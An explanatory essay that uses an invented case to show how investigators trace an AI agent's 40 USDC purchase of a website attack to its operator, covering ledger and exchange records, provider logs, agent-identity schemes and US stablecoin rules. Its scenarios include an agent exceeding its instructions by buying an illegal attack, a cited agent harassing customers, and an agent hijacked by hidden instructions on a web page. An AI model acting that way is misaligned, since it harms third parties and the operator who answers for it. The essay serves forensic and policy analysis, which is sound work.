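He, Shan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* that legal responsibility needs verifiable links from the action to the agent and from the agent to a specific person or company. They add that the person may be a front for someone else.

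### A hypothetical case

The following case is invented. A flood of junk traffic knocks a ticket shop's website offline for an afternoon. Police later seize the server of a business that sells such attacks. Its order book lists an attack on the shop, with an order reference and a price of 40 USDC. The ledger of the Base network contains these transfers:

```
3 January   X -> W   200 USDC
3 March     W -> S    40 USDC
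9 March     W -> D     5 USDC
```

The order book lists S as the seller's address. W is an agent's wallet. A tracing program labels X as an exchange's main wallet. It also groups W with another account, E, because both have paid into D, a deposit address at the same exchange.

| Record | Who holds it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers | Anyone with a copy of the ledger | Permanently |
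| Identity documents and withdrawals | The exchange | Generally five years under US rules |
| Wallet account, logins and spending limits | The wallet company | Varies with the company and its regulator |
| Payment requests | The seller and the facilitator | No general minimum |
| Server rental and logins | The hosting company | Often weeks or months; US police can have them preserved for 90 days, then 90 more |
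| Instructions to the model and its replies | The AI provider | Often 30 days or less, and some business customers arrange for no logs at all |

### From the wallet to the operator

The ledger shows that W's key authorised the payment to S. The order book connects that payment to the attack if its time and amount match only one order.

The tracing program's grouping gives police a lead on who controls W. The exchange tells them that D belongs to Mara, who resells concert tickets and competes with the shop. The link to Mara is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who controlled W could have sent five dollars to D.

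The January transfer is better evidence. The exchange's records show that the 200 USDC came from Mara's account, and withdrawing it required her login. But people also send money to wallets they don't own, so Mara might have been paying a freelancer. The account could also be in her name while somebody else uses it.

A wallet company submitted the transfer to D and paid the fee, so police know whom to ask about W. The company created W for a customer account, so its records connect the two without any heuristic. The account uses Mara's email address and has a limit of $50 per session. Mara runs three agents, which monitor prices, answer customers and place advertisements. All three use the same wallet login, so the company cannot tell which of them paid. The identity system that He and colleagues describe has a similar limit, which they acknowledge. An agent's sub-agents can share its key,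 so a signature identifies only the group.

The facilitator that handled the payment has a request for a "30-minute load test". The seller wrote that description, so we can learn little from it about what the buyer knew, even though it seems innocent because website owners buy load tests to check their own servers.

The AI provider can help trace an agent to the account behind it. Chocron, Ben Chayim and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, explain that the victim sees what an agent did but not whose account it runs on, while the provider sees the account but not what the agent did in the outside world. They propose that an authorised body put a distinctive signal in something the agent will read, then ask providers to search their logs from a narrow period for that signal.

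The signal can be a random code or any long string that is unique in that period. The seller's order reference would work if the agent read it on the order page. Police could ask the main AI providers to search their logs from around the time of the payment for the reference, and one might find it in a session of Mara's price-monitoring agent. Police would have to ask before the provider deleted the log.

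Even an exact match could mislead, because somebody who knew the reference could have put it in Mara's logs by typing it into a chat with her customer-service agent. The session should therefore also contain the agent's request to pay 40 USDC, made just before the transfer.

A careful criminal can have software reword everything before the model reads it, which destroys such codes. For this situation, Chocron and colleagues use combinations of ordinary features, such as a page's purpose and layout or a caller's mood. Their detector for web pages declared a match when it found at least four of five features. It recognised 96.9% of the marked pages but also matched 10.6% of the unmarked ones. If 10,000 unrelated sessions were active at the time and matched at the same rate as the unmarked pages, about 1,060 would match by chance. A stricter rule for conversations, which required six of nine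 features, falsely matched 0.2%, or about 20 sessions in 10,000, but found only 79% of the marked conversations. A provider can use such matches to decide which accounts to examine, but not to identify a culprit.

Hosting records can show who rented the server that ran the agent and which IP addresses they logged in from. Here they also lead to Mara. But if her accounts at the wallet company, the hosting company and the AI provider all use one email address, someone who broke into her mailbox could have taken over all three, so three matching records may be little stronger as evidence than one.

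### What the operator intended

Even if the evidence shows that Mara operated the agent, she may not have committed a crime. The main US offence for an attack like this requires intentional damage, so an operator who only supervised an agent badly has not committed it, though the shop might sue for negligence. US courts treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. An operator who turned off purchase alerts to avoid seeing what the agent was buying is therefore in a worse position than one who forgot to turn them on.

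The AI provider's log is often the best evidence of intent. The instruction "take their site down on Friday" shows intent to attack far more clearly than "make sure we outsell them this weekend". But the log contains only what reached the model, so it may leave out a conversation in which Mara told an employee what to type. Her later actions also matter. For example, raising the spending limit after seeing the charge would count against her.

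#### The agent exceeded its instructions

Suppose Mara asked only for more sales, and the agent bought the attack on its own initiative. The wallet, the account and the session are all hers, so the proof of control is as strong as before, but there is no longer proof that she intended the attack. Chocron and colleagues give the example of an agent told to reduce cancellations that finds guilt-laden messages effective and ends up harassing customers.

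The remaining question is whether Mara should have prevented the purchase. Her $50 spending limit did not block the illegal $40 purchase, but a list of permitted recipients would have. Courts have little experience judging what counts as reasonable supervision of an agent. A second incident would be much harder to excuse, because she would already have known what the agent might do.

#### Somebody hijacked the agent

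If the agent bought the attack because of hidden instructions on a web page, every record correctly leads to Mara, even though someone else made the choice. The provider's log should still contain those instructions in the text the agent read, even if whoever wrote the page has since deleted it.

If somebody stole Mara's login instead, the instruction came through her account and looks like hers. Only the login records, such as the IP address or device, might differ.

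An operator could also fake a hijacking by putting the instruction on a page she controls and sending the agent there. Investigators should therefore check who published the page, why the agent visited it, and whether other people's agents that read it also tried to pay S.

#### The model ran on the operator's own computer

Anyone can download some capable models and run them without an AI provider. Chocron and colleagues exclude agents that run on such models from their method and accept that a criminal can escape it by using one. A downloaded model that runs through a commercial service still leaves logs there, and large models need powerful hardware, which many people rent.

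Without provider logs, proof of control depends on whether the key to W was on Mara's computer and whether her exchange account funded W. Her computer may also contain the agent's logs, but she could have edited them. Proof of intent has to come from other evidence, such as her messages or a dispute with the shop. The lack of provider logs should not count against her, because people also run their own models for privacy or to save money.

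#### The operator blames the agent

If Mara claims that her agent acted alone, she concedes that the agent was hers, which largely settles who controlled the wallet. Only her intent is then in dispute, and the logs, if they exist, may show whether she gave the order.

If they don't, investigators could run the same model many times with the instructions she says she gave and count how often it buys an attack. If it never does in 200 runs, the true rate is probably below 1.5%. But an agent with a 1.5% chance of buying one each day would have a 78% chance of doing so at least once in 100 days. A test with no purchases therefore undermines her story only if it has many more runs than the agent had opportunities. The provider may also have changed or withdrawn the model by then.

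### Proposals to give agents an identity

Several proposals would link an agent to a verified owner before anything goes wrong. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) lists secure digital identities, identifiers for individual instances of a system, and user-set permissions that leave auditable logs. It describes all of these as too new to assess and lists cost, integration with existing systems and resistance to tampering as difficulties.

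China has built a national system. He and colleagues, who work for a technology company and three of the state bodies involved, wrote in July 2026 that it would open to the public in the third quarter of that year. It works as follows:

1. A person proves their identity once to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security. The service gives the State Information Center, a separate government body, a reference number but no name.
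2. The center links the number to the public key of each agent the person registers, and issues a credential for that agent.
3. When an online service demands accountability, the agent uses the credential to prove that a verified person stands behind it. The service keeps the proof but never learns who the person is.
4. To trace an agent, a legal authority obtains the reference number from the center and then the name from the ministry.

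This design gives victims a way to reach a responsible person without revealing operators' identities to every company their agents deal with. The main objection is that both bodies belong to the same state, which could compel them to combine their records, and cryptography can't prevent that. The center can also see which agents belong to the same unnamed person. Registration is voluntary, and a criminal could pay someone else to register.

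A seller of illegal attacks, like the one in Mara's case, has no reason to ask a customer's agent for a credential, so identity schemes would help only if the exchange or wallet company demanded one.

Banks and card networks are developing "know your agent" checks, named after the know-your-customer rules that make financial firms verify their clients. *Know your agent* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Zhuoqun Bian, president of Ant Digital Technologies, described these checks as the industry's next compliance challenge. According to *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026), Visa and Mastercard have released products for managing agent risks and are working on a shared protocol with Ant International. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) reports that Visa and J.P. Morgan's Kinexys are among those running pilots.

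Supporters of identity checks want businesses to know whom they are dealing with before accepting an agent's money. He et al. object that individuals and small firms would have to identify themselves to every platform their agents use, and that platforms have often exploited such information.

Governments are at an earlier stage. PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that Britain's financial regulator will develop a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability. In the United States, PYMNTS's *Sen. Mark Warner Plans Bill to Regulate AI Agents* (2026) reports that the senator was preparing legislation in June. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026) describes lawmakers' discussion of such agents in September.

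Logging duties would help more than identity checks in a case like Mara's, because the provider's log can provide evidence of both control and intent. The EU's AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but a shopping agent would not normally be classed as high-risk. Chocron and colleagues argue for a standard way to search logs because investigators can already solve single incidents by combining financial trails, platform records and legal process, but not as fast as agents may cause them.

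The objection is privacy, since the logs contain people's conversations and storing them for longer exposes them to theft. Chocron and colleagues propose keeping the search inside the provider, accepting only authorised requests, and requiring a review before anyone acts on a match.

### Freezing tokens and the withdrawn rules

The GENIUS Act, the 2025 US law on dollar tokens such as USDC, requires issuers to be able to carry out lawful freezing and seizure orders. In April 2026 the Treasury proposed money laundering and sanctions rules for these issuers. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), federal law had never before explicitly required any class of US persons to have a sanctions compliance programme. The firm also mentions seizure warrants for tokens held by third parties. According to the consultancy BDO, comments closed on 9 June and the final rule should take effect by 18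 January 2027.

A separate proposal would make issuers verify their customers' identities, according to Willkie's *FinCEN issues joint proposed rule* (2026). But PYMNTS's *Stablecoin KYC Debate Moves to Exchanges and Wallets* (2026) points out that a token may pass through several wallets and intermediaries before anyone redeems it. The issuer might deal only with the exchange that sold Mara the tokens.

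The argument for freezing is that a thief can move tokens in seconds. But a freeze based on a false merge would also lock the funds of strangers, such as the other customers of a platform that funds all its users' wallets. Someone could even send stolen tokens to a rival, hoping the issuer would freeze the rival's wallet. Freezing only the disputed amount, for a limited time and with a quick way to appeal, would reduce the harm but not remove it.

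While adding duties for issuers, the Treasury has dropped proposals aimed at other parts of the trail. On 5 October 2026 its financial crimes agency, FinCEN, withdrew a proposed special measure on cryptocurrency mixing and a proposal that would have required financial firms to record, verify and report certain transactions with unhosted wallets, whose owners hold their own keys (FinCEN, 2026). FinCEN said it had considered the public comments, and cited the administration's deregulatory agenda and a wish for rules that are "fit-for-purpose". In November it also withdrew a plan to collect identifying information on smaller cross-border transfers, including cryptocurrency, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*.

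According to the AMLP Forum, a network for anti-money-laundering professionals, supporters of the mixer proposal argued that groups such as Hamas and the North Korean state use mixers, and that more transparency would hinder them. Critics objected that the proposal covered too much. Its definition of mixing included the use of single-use addresses, which many ordinary Bitcoin wallets rely on to handle change.

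Withdrawing the proposals would make no difference to Mara's case, because no mixer was involved and the wallet proposal would have applied only to transactions above $3,000. It matters more when an operator gives an agent its own key and a large balance, since the exchange that funds the wallet will not have to ask who holds it.

### Reporting and testing a trail

Investigators should treat a cluster as a lead. Haslhofer, Hanslbauer and colleagues (2023) did this in *Increasing the Efficiency of Cryptoasset Investigations by Connecting the Cases*, using cases from a Bavarian prosecution office to find which of 34 investment frauds and 1,793 extortion emails were connected. They filtered out coinjoins and used only the common-input heuristic, because they considered other heuristics too prone to false positives. For the frauds, clustering expanded 83 known addresses to 1,563. They found links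 for 41% of the frauds and 96.9% of the extortion cases, and advised caution about clusters that an exchange manages.

A report that goes to a judge should give the basis of each link separately. For Mara's case it could look like this:

| Claim | Basis | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| W paid S 40 USDC | Ledger, no heuristic | A misread record |
| S belongs to the seller | Seized order book | Errors in the seller's books |
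| W and E have one owner | Deposit-address rule | Somebody else paid into D from W |
| Mara funded W | Exchange records | A stolen login or a borrowed identity |
| Mara's agent made the payment | Wallet account and AI provider's log | A stolen login; a planted order reference |
| Mara ordered the attack | Instructions in the log | A hijacked account; missing context |

The deposit-address link is much weaker than the others, but the case against Mara doesn't depend on it, so the report can leave it out of the conclusion.

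Confirmation should come from a source that the suspect could not have altered, such as the exchange's withdrawal record rather than a log file from Mara's own server. Anyone who might want to frame her should also be unable to alter it. Three accounts that depend on one mailbox are weaker confirmation than one record that doesn't, because someone with access to the mailbox could tamper with all three.

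Finally, investigators should test whether somebody planted the link, even if the suspect hasn't suggested it. They can list who had a reason to plant it, work out what that person would have needed, and look for the traces they would have left. In Mara's case, the payment to D is the suspicious one, because it came six days after the attack and moved five dollars from the agent's wallet to her own exchange account for no obvious purpose. The wallet company can check which device logged in on 9 March. If the device was Mara's, planting becomes less likely. If nobody recognises it, police should ask whether the same device was logged in on 3 March, when the agent bought the attack.
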